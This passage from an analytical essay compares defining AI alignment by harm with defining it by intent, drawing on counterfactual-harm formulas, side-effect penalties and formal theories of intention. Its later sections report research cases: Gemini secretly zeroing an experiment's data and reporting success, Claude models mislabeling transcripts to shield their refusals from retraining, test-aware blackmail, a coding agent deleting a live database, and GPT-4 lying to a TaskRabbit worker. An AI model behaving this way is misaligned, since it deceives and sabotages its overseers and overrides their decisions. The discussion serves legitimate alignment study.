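
An obvious objection is that MCAS isn't AI. A defender of the argument can answer that Boeing could have built the same function with a neural network, and that the example is about aligned systems in general. That answers the objection, but a deeper one remains, because Christiano's aligned assistant tries to do what the operator wants, and MCAS had no representation of what anyone wanted. It did something its designers usually wanted because they had built it that way, so it is more like the agent that fetches oranges with no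 regard for H. MCAS shows that a system can work as specified and kill people, but it is an imperfect example of intent alignment in Christiano's sense.

Other people reply that the aircraft as a whole was misaligned, because a system that includes the sensors didn't do what its designers intended. The defender can accept this and still maintain that MCAS, the part that issued the fatal command, was aligned. But then a verdict based on intent can depend on where we draw the boundary of the system. A verdict based on harm is less sensitive to the boundary here, because both MCAS and the whole aircraft helped to cause the deaths. Engineers can't tell from that verdict which part to repair, though, and for that they need something like Hubinger's decomposition.

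The designers surely didn't want MCAS to push the nose down in response to false data on those two flights, so one reply is that it wasn't aligned with them. But this reply replaces "trying to do what people want" with "doing what people want", which is much closer to the definition by harm. If doing something the designers would have rejected were enough to make a system misaligned, the assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges would be misaligned too, and Christiano says it isn't.

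The crashes reflect a design flaw, not just bad luck. Sensors fail, and the aircraft carried a second one that MCAS could have used as a check. Boeing's later version of the software compares the two. In Hubinger's terms, the original MCAS was not capability robust, because it performed well only when its single sensor gave correct readings.

### The case for judging by harm

The strongest reason to define alignment by harm is that a system's good intent doesn't help the people it harms. The passengers on the two flights didn't choose MCAS, and most had probably never heard of it, so they had no say in whose wishes it followed. *Aligned with Whom?* concludes that social alignment will generally need outside intervention and a broader framework of governance, because a system can serve its operator well while harming other people.

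Outcomes are also easier to observe than aims. Großmann objects to inferring misalignment from outcomes alone but accepts that intentions are not directly observable. PocketOS could establish that its production database was gone without knowing why the agent had deleted it. A standard based on harm makes it harder for a company to excuse the damage by redescribing what its system was trying to do. Slow or widely spread harms are harder to observe, and even after a plane crash, investigators need a long time to establish which component caused what.

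The definition by harm also doesn't require a theory of machine minds. The commenter who had trouble with capability robustness found impact alignment more or less clear, but thought Hubinger's account of intent alignment raised difficult problems. An agent's behavioural objective is formally defined as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour, and nobody has made clear what "perfect" means here. Investigators can find that MCAS pushed the plane's nose down without deciding whether it was trying to do anything. They could apply the same standard to a language model, or to a system that combines several models with ordinary software.

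Finally, people judge most other engineering by its results. Arbital's *AI alignment* compares AI to bridges, which have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because not falling down is part of what it means to build a bridge. Yudkowsky uses the comparison to argue that good outcomes should be part of the job of building advanced AI from the start. It also supports judging the finished system by its results, since an inspector wouldn't pass a bridge that was about to collapse just because its builders meant it to stand. The comparison is less helpful for deciding what counts as a failure, because people agree much more readily that a bridge has fallen down than that an AI system has done harm.

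## How harm is measured

A bad outcome isn't always a harm. When a patient dies in hospital, the doctors may have killed him, or they may have done all they could for someone who was going to die anyway. Philosophers often separate these cases by asking what would have happened otherwise. On the best-known version, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. In the deleted database example, the company would still have its data if the agent had left the database alone, so the deletion harmed the company.

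### Problems with the comparison

The simple comparison gives strange results in some cases, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) works through many of them. One problem is pre-emption, where one cause produces a loss just before another would have. In one example, rebels are about to kill everyone in a nearby refugee camp, but a military drone bombs the refugees first by mistake. The refugees would have died anyway, so the simple comparison implies, absurdly, that the bombing did them no harm. In the same way, the agent would have done the company no harm if a failing disk would have destroyed the database an hour later.

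The simple comparison also treats every failure to benefit someone as a harm. For example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it sounds wrong to say that Batman harmed him.

Finally, the phrase "without it" is ambiguous about what would have happened instead. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is better off than if the Joker had sprayed both eyes, but worse off than if the Joker had left him alone.

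Beckers and colleagues also give a more practical example of this problem. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. Its rules give the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but it would crash in eight, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, his injuries would have been much worse. Bob says that if it had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt. The manufacturer and Bob can agree on every fact about the crash and still disagree about whether the car harmed him, because they compare what happened with different alternatives.

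The philosopher Bradley concluded from such cases that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and should be replaced by better-behaved concepts. Both formal definitions below are attempts to repair the concept instead.

### A formula for counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula. They deal with the choice of alternative by naming a default action, such as giving a patient a placebo, and measuring harm against that. When there are separate possible outcomes, the harm done by an action is:

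h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(a₀, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action the agent took, x is the situation (for instance, the patient's medical history) and y is the outcome. The default action is a₀, and y′ is an outcome that might have followed from it. U measures how good a result is for the person affected. P(y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y′, given a, x and y. For each possible y′, the formula takes how much better off the person would have been under the default, or zero if they would have been no better off. It then weights these amounts by their probabilities and adds them up, as shown by Σ.

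The probability is the difficult part of the formula because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. The formula therefore needs a causal model, a set of equations for how actions and background conditions produce outcomes. Statistics on outcomes aren't enough, as the paper's main example shows.

A disease kills half of the people who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, so half of those 40% die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. For every 100 patients, the figures work out as follows, if the effect of a treatment doesn't depend on whether the patient would have recovered without it:

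| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived.

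The survival rate doesn't show this difference because harms offset benefits. The paper proves that the expected gain from an action, compared with the default, always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This is 0.3 − 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for Treatment 2. An agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability) therefore assigns both treatments the same gain of 0.3.

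### Needlessly harmful maximisers

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that for almost any user whose preferences depend on outcomes, conditions could change so that an agent maximising that user's expected utility can choose a strictly harmful action. This holds even if developers retrain the agent under the new conditions. They also prove this for agents with any other objective that scores only what was done and what happened, including objectives learned from human feedback.

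The theorem is narrower than it sounds for an agent that maximises the user's own utility. Such an agent already chooses an action with the highest expected utility, so a less harmful action can at best match that utility. The agent may pick Treatment 2, but it doesn't have to, and a rule that breaks ties in favour of the less harmful action would prevent this.

Near-ties probably matter more in practice. The paper illustrates this with a model, based on clinical trial data, of how patients respond to different doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. The dose with the greatest expected improvement is 19.3 mg a day. When Richens and colleagues subtract the expected harm, multiplied by a weight λ of 100, from the expected utility, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small improvements in symptoms come with large increases in harm, and a lower dose can remove 90% of the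 harm while reducing the treatment's effect by 2%.

Harm aversion is different from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment by any factor up to twenty, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by twenty, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. A risk-averse assistant shrinks or cancels the investment and never takes the free $10, because its objective doesn't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone, and never reduces Alice's expected return.

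### Default action or default utility

Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in every 100, but the formula counts only 10 of them as harmed, because the other 10 would have died of the disease. This is another case of pre-emption, for which Richens and colleagues have a more complicated version of their measure that follows particular causal paths from the action to the outcome. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose the paths.

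Their own definition uses a default utility, a level of wellbeing that serves as the standard, instead of a default action. An action harms someone if the person ends up below that level and taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" is used here in a technical sense, which is tested by changing the action while holding some other facts as they actually were. In the drone case, one can hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. The refugees would then have lived without the bomb, so the bomb caused their deaths and harmed them. By the same reasoning, all 20 deaths under Treatment 2 would presumably count as harm.

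The default utility also explains why Batman doesn't harm Robin by not giving him golf clubs. Robin had no reason to expect any, so his default is to have none. If he had been Batman's caddy for years and had received a new set every season, his default would be to receive one, and not giving him the clubs would count as harm.

Beckers and colleagues argue that measuring harm against a default action gives the wrong result when someone does the right thing and it turns out badly. For example, a doctor prescribes the standard medicine, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so by the formula there was no harm. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident.

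Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition counts some harmless actions as harmful, is too hard to compute except in simple models, and can't handle their drug-dose example, where both doses and outcomes vary continuously. Beckers and colleagues admit that the computation is intractable in general, but expect the models people use in practice to be small. They give no general method for choosing the default, and say that reasonable people can disagree about which one to use.

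This disagreement can change whether an agent counts as aligned when alignment is defined by harm. In version 1 of the database example, the engineer wrongly tells the agent that the database is unused. If the default is what a competent assistant would do with that information, which is to delete the database, the agent has caused no harm. If the default is that the company keeps its data, the agent has caused harm. Someone who defines alignment by harm can therefore choose a default like the first and reach much the same verdict as someone who defines it by intent. Anyone who measures harm against a default should state the default before looking at the case.

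### Penalties for side effects

Measuring counterfactual harm requires a utility function for the people affected. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed methods that don't need one. These methods apply to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designers subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent changes its surroundings more than necessary. They wanted to prevent side effects like the one Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with a robot and a vase.

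Earlier methods penalised an agent for making it impossible to return to the starting state. This treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad, since neither can be undone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the damage. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d, where:

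d = (1/N) × Σ max{R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0}

In this formula, c is the current state of the world and b is the baseline, the state to compare it with. N is the number of possible states, and Σ adds up the results for every state s. R(b, s) measures how easily the agent could reach s from the baseline, and R(c, s) does the same from the current state. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach s and 0 if it can't. The penalty d is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. The designers choose β, which sets how much the penalty counts against the reward.

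The researchers tested their methods in gridworlds, which are simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. A simple example is a board with two rows of three squares. The agent starts at the top left, its goal is at the top right, and a vase stands between them. Stepping on the vase breaks it permanently. The agent can be on any of the other five squares while the vase is intact, and on any of the six once it is broken, so there are eleven possible states.

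At the start the agent can reach all eleven states. After it breaks the vase it can reach only six, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. If it walks round through the bottom row, it can still reach all eleven and the penalty is 0. The detour takes four moves instead of two. If the agent loses one point per move, breaking the vase saves it two points, so it will go round only if β × 5/11 is more than 2, which means β must be above 4.4.

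An agent asked to make an omelette has to break eggs. If irreversible actions only carry a penalty, it will break them when the reward is large enough, but an absolute ban on such actions would prevent it from ever making the omelette.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) generalised the idea under the name attainable utility preservation. They give the agent auxiliary goals besides its main one, calculate how much reward it could still collect if it switched to each of them, and penalise any action that changes these amounts compared with doing nothing. Breaking a vase, for example, is penalised because it changes the reward available under any auxiliary goal that involves the vase.

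The auxiliary goals don't have to be sensible. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five prevented side effects in a test. They take this as evidence that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others, so an agent that keeps its options open in general will probably also be able to do what its designers really wanted.

The penalty covers increases in ability as well as decreases because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. In five gridworld tests, an agent using the full method avoided pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off-switch, undoing its own work, and blocking a pallet. An ordinary agent failed the tests with the crate, the person and the off-switch. However, the successful agent planned ahead with a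 perfect model of its world, and a version without such a model failed the off-switch test.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, say one reason side effects matter is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They give the agent an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state of the world. An agent that breaks the vase loses the reward for any task that needs the vase, such as putting flowers in it.

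On its own, this gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. If someone is eating, any future task that involves the food will soon be impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. The paper's solution is to ignore tasks that would have become impossible anyway if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing.

All three methods protect the agent's options, so they protect people only to the extent that people's interests depend on those options. Leaking a medical record might not reduce what an agent can do, so a penalty of this kind could miss the harm entirely.

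### Why the baseline matters

The result also depends heavily on the baseline. An obvious choice is the state of the world when the agent started work. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2018 in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once he eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. With this baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the sushi off the belt on its way to an unrelated goal.

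Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. The agent then has no reason to touch the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But this baseline can reward offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own good work. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent continued to be penalized for it. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Similarly, an agent rewarded for recovering a lost database could gain by deleting it again.

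Turner and colleagues avoided this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline passed the vase test.

But harm can arrive later than the action that causes it. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, it will break even if the agent does nothing more. Turner and colleagues describe a similar case with an off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns one point a step, and each later step counts for 0.4% less than the one before. Staying on forever then earns 250 points. If the agent waits one step before disabling the switch, it still gets 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. If the agent instead compares disabling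 the switch with doing nothing until the shutdown, the penalty is 250. The usual remedy is therefore to simulate the effects of each choice some way into the future.

Even a stepwise baseline with simulated futures doesn't always work. In an example from the future-tasks paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open the wind will knock over a vase. The baseline penalises the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended going back to a baseline that runs from the start of the task. That gives the agent a reason to close the door, but the same kind of baseline produced offsetting in the vase test. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an effect of the agent's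 own action, and the baseline alone can't distinguish between them, even though people want only the first.

Doing nothing may also be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car changes nothing, so the car is not penalized for the spill. A stepwise baseline also never penalizes inaction. The household robot in Baum's example would receive no penalty for standing still while the bus hit the child, and could receive one for pushing the bystander aside.

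A heavy penalty can also make an agent useless. In tests by Turner and colleagues, the agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, but this ended the episode and the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal. Finishing therefore earned a total of 1 minus the penalty weight, and when the weight was above 1, the agent never finished.

### From gridworlds to language models

These methods are now mainly of historical interest. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of possible states, which Krakovna and colleagues said was not tractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. Nobody can list the possible states of a company's server. *The alignment problem*, a research note with references checked in April 2026, still describes extending attainable utility preservation to language-model agents as unresolved.

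*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the structure of the penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple checks. Each overseer scores the agent's proposed action and a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores, and the agent takes the action with the best balance of usefulness and penalty. The weight on the penalty rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to a target the user chooses.

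Overman and Bayati report that weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on programming tasks. However, their guarantee holds only if the agent rarely does damage when it is cautious enough, so the fallback has to be safe. The method can control the rate of harm, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count as harmful.

### Expected harm

An agent has to choose before it knows how things will turn out. The usual way to measure harm in advance is to multiply the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

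expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first possible outcome, s₁ is its severity, and so on. Richens and colleagues use counterfactual harm as the severity, which gives the figure of 0.1 for Treatment 2.

Suppose losing the live database would cost the company $500,000 and deleting an unused one would cost nothing. In version 1, given the engineer's assurance, the chance that the database is live might be 1%, so the expected harm is $5,000. In version 2, where the agent never checked, a 10% chance gives $50,000. In version 3, given the warning, the chance might be 80%, which gives $400,000. The actual loss is the same each time, but the expected harm is eighty times higher in version 3 than in version 1. Even $5,000 is a lot compared with the cost of a backup, and a backup would make the mistake reversible and reduce its severity to perhaps an hour's work.

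The misinformed agent therefore fares better under a definition based on expected harm than under one based on actual harm. Großmann would judge alignment by what was knowable beforehand, partly because consequences have no clear end date. But expected harm depends on whose probabilities we use. If we use the agent's own, an agent that never considers that the database might be live has an expected harm of zero, however careless it is. It makes more sense to use the probabilities a careful person would have assigned with the same information and a reasonable amount of checking.

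Adding up harm to different people raises another problem. A policy certain to kill one person has the same expected number of deaths as one that exposes a thousand people each to a 0.1% risk of death, but many people would not regard the two as equally bad. Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up individual harms, weighted by probability, is not always appropriate.

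## How intent is found in a machine

Anyone who defines alignment by intent needs a way to find out what a system was trying to do. The same problem comes up with people, and philosophers approach it by distinguishing aims, means and foreseen side effects. An aim is an outcome the agent wants for its own sake. A means is an outcome the agent brings about to help achieve the aim. A foreseen side effect is an outcome the agent expects but that is not part of its reason for acting.

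The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, so their deaths are a means. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die, so their deaths are a side effect. According to the doctrine, a reason that justifies causing deaths as a side effect may not justify causing the same deaths as a means.

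It can be hard to tell a means from a side effect. Philosophers call this the closeness problem, and a paper also titled *The Doctrine of Double Effect* ranks it among the hardest problems in applying the doctrine. When an agent deletes a database to free disk space, erasing the files and losing the data are very nearly the same event, so it is unclear whether the agent intended the loss or only foresaw it.

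### The intentional stance

It isn't obvious that a machine has aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a way to avoid this question in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Someone who takes the intentional stance towards something treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player does this when she expects a computer to protect its queen. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett counts anything that people can predict this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

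On this view, nobody has to settle whether the computer has beliefs. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), an essay by the philosopher Stephen Stich, quotes Dennett's claim that "some computers undeniably are intentional systems", because the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict what they do. Anyone who knows the rule followed by MCAS, the Boeing flight software, can predict it from that rule and gains nothing by adding that it wanted to keep the plane level. But nobody can predict a coding agent's next step by inspecting the billions of numbers in its model, while assuming that "it is trying to free disk space" works fairly well.

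Dennett also wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict its behaviour. Two observers can therefore ascribe different aims to the same system and predict it equally well, as long as both aims lead to the same behaviour. If every maze has its exit in the bottom right corner, "it wants the exit" and "it wants the corner" predict the same moves, and observers can find out which is right only by testing the system in a maze with the exit somewhere else.

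### Formal definitions of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this kind of comparison into a definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. They assume that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its own beliefs and preferences. An agent that does a then intends to affect an outcome O if:

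EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O as a would have left it)

Here EU is expected utility and a′ is the best of the alternatives being compared. If the agent could get O without doing a, some alternative would have at least as much expected utility as a.

The simple test fails when an agent has two reasons to act, either of which would be enough. In one example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if one of them were going to die anyway, because it would kill the other. The simple test therefore implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead apply the test to sets of outcomes and look for the smallest set that satisfies it, which here contains both deaths.

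They also distinguish intending to affect something from intending a particular result. A surgeon performs a dangerous operation on a patient with lung cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but he didn't intend the death. The intended result is the one the agent values most among those it thinks possible.

What someone intends also depends on which alternatives we consider. Suppose a man can take either of two jobs that each pay $1,000, and he picks the one that will impress his girlfriend over the one that will please his parents. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model. Measuring intention therefore requires choosing a default, much as measuring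 harm does.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the basic idea but correct a flaw. They imagine a recommendation algorithm that scores well whenever a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the algorithm, though it can't make this happen. Because the earlier definition picks out the best possible result, it implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues instead define intent for particular outcomes in particular circumstances. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend only what it believes its own action causes.

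Their examples cover the philosophers' three categories. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect. A robot that fetches coffee intends every necessary step, including resisting anyone who tries to switch it off, because it would skip any step that was going to happen anyway. The definition also depends on what the agent believes. A man driving to murder his uncle loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

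### The test applied to the database

In version 3 of the database example, the agent sees a warning that other programs are using the database and deletes the database anyway. In version 4, the agent wants to do damage. Suppose the agent in version 3 gives free space a value of 10 and the loss of the data a value of −1, because it slightly prefers that the data survive, while the agent in version 4 gives free space a value of 0 and the loss of the data a value of 10.

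| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the database | 9 | 10 |
| Leaving it alone, if the disk would have had room anyway | 10 | 0 |
| Leaving it alone, if the company would have lost the data anyway | −1 | 10 |
| Intended outcome | Free space | Loss of the data |

In version 3 the loss is only a side effect, no matter how clearly the warning described it. Ward and colleagues deliberately define intent to cover direct intent but not indirect intent, which also includes side effects that the agent was almost certain would follow. The law has several categories for such cases.

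But the closeness problem also arises here. If "the database is gone" is a single outcome, the agent in version 3 did intend it, because erasing the database is how the agent frees the space. The loss is a side effect only if the model lists the freed space and the lost data as separate outcomes.

The table also doesn't settle whether the agent in version 3 is aligned by Christiano's definition, because an agent can disregard what the engineer wants without intending any harm. A more useful test would be to change what the engineer wants, for example by having him say that he would rather have a full disk than lose a database in use. An agent trying to do what he wants would then leave the database alone, while one trying only to free space would still delete it.

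### Inferring intent from behaviour

Nobody has a list of what a real AI system values, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that relies only on behaviour. The tester changes the situation so that the outcome will happen whatever the system does, then checks whether the system acts differently. If so, the system intended the outcome.

They apply this to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In the original training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course.

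Ward and colleagues then tried the test on the language model GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4's first answer was intended to get him medical help.

A third trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, this means that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised that the instructions were for C-4 until the user named it, in which case teaching him was unintentional. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the new wording shifted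 the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case teaching him may have been intentional. We can't tell which explanation is right from GPT-4's behaviour alone, because the added sentence did more than establish that the user already knew how to make C-4.

This is a serious limitation for language models, which can react to small changes in wording. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition matches the one based on beliefs and preferences if the system responds optimally to every change and switches its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They say it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

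### Ordinary mistakes and knowing misconduct

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report Anthropic published in July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish current models that miss a harm from those that recognise it and go ahead. They point out that the two cases need different safeguards. They placed models from six developers in simulated workplaces, where another AI system played the users and colleagues. For their main scenarios, they ran each model 20 times and had GPT-5.5 classify the transcripts. They deliberately searched for situations that produce misconduct, so their figures don't estimate how often it happens in real use, and they warn against using the figures to rank models.

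Evidence about a model's motives includes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objects to an experiment at an AI company, and the project lead overrules it. In its chain of thought, the model notes that cancelling the job would alert the team, then writes, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It replaces the experiment's data with zeros so that the run has no effect, then reports success. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of its 20 runs and openly in 8 more. An ordinary mistake is a poor explanation for the secret cases.

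The fraud scenario is harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 helped a company founder send investors a misleading figure before it had read a lawyer's instruction not to send a figure without her approval. After reading the instruction, it removed a $35,000 payment to the founder from a spreadsheet. It never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. In a similar run, it recognised that the figure was misleading and refused to send it. This shows that GPT-5.5 was able to recognise the problem, but doesn't show that it did so in the first run. Gemini 3 Flash's case is clearer, because it wrote "Red flag!" in its reasoning and sent the notices anyway.

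Lynch and colleagues conclude that models generally complied with harmful requests because they failed to detect the harm. This seems too confident, because for GPT-5.5 it rests largely on what the model didn't write, and they warn that written reasoning may not reflect a model's actual reasoning. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20–30% of cases. Outside researchers may not even have the full written reasoning. The excerpts in Anthropic's report are summaries from the companies' public services.

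Investigators can also ask the model what it did. When the project lead asked Gemini whether the experiment had used the approved data, it admitted that it had loaded zeros and had hidden this to avoid detection. Investigators can check the files for the zeros, but they can't check the stated motive that way. In another run, Gemini confessed after the project lead caught it, and its reasoning described the confession as a way to start an investigation that would halt the project. The PocketOS agent's confession is just as hard to check, since the logs can show whether it verified anything but not why it didn't.

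### Changing the evidence and rerunning the model

The most convincing part of Anthropic's report is an experiment that changes one sentence and runs the model again. Lynch and colleagues took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for example because the work would help a government spy on its citizens. They asked several models, including Sonnet 4.6, to label each transcript as compliant or non-compliant with the instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

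In the standard version, the prompt says that developers will use transcripts labelled non-compliant to discourage similar behaviour in future models. A model that approves of the refusals then has a reason to give the wrong label. In the reversed version, developers will discourage whatever the model labels compliant, so the correct label no longer threatens the refusals. A third version leaves out the sentence about consequences. Each model gave 90 answers per version, and these are the shares of wrong labels for two of them:

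| Model | Standard | Reversed | No stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% | 18.9% |

The transcripts are equally hard to understand in every version. If the models were just misreading them, the errors shouldn't depend so much on what happens to the labels afterwards. The reversed version is also close to the test that Ward and colleagues propose. Once the refusals are safe without a false label, the models mostly stop giving false labels.

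Some of the wrong labels were probably ordinary errors. When no consequence was stated, models sometimes mislabeled an ethical refusal because they reasoned that it complied with a higher-level rule. If Mythos Preview would have made the same errors in the standard version, they account for about a third of its wrong labels there. The experiment shows that the stated consequence influenced the model overall, but it can't identify which labels were knowingly false.

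Lynch and colleagues tried to close that loophole with a stricter definition of compliance. Mythos Preview's share of wrong labels in the standard version fell to 6.7%, largely because 75.6% of its answers no longer gave a valid label, often because it deliberately refused. When they used the original definition but added an explicit option to decline, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 4.4% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 26.7% of the time. These wrong labels are harder to excuse because the model could have declined instead.

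Models from other developers were wrong much less often in the standard version (11.1% for GPT-5.5, for instance). However, Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so other models may have had less reason to protect them.

A real incident is much harder to rerun. Investigators would have to recreate the server, the files and the agent's instructions, then change only the fact they wanted to test. Even then, they would learn how often the model behaves this way in that situation but could not be certain why it did so during the incident.

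### Looking inside the model

A model produces numbers called activations as it works through a prompt. Researchers can sometimes link a pattern in these numbers to a concept and then suppress it. Lynch and colleagues mention that Anthropic suppressed the patterns for recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an older scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, this raised the blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. The original 0% rate had apparently depended in part on the model recognising that the situation was a test.

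This method doesn't rely on the model's own account of itself. But recognising a test is different from intending harm, and Lynch and colleagues report no comparable pattern for intent. Suppressing a pattern may disturb other things the model is doing. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a customer such as PocketOS doesn't have.

### The case against reading intent into behaviour

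Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think researchers have been too quick to find intent in AI systems. They compare research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers wrote down impressive cases like this one without asking how often such combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

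Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who tell it usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for GPT-4.

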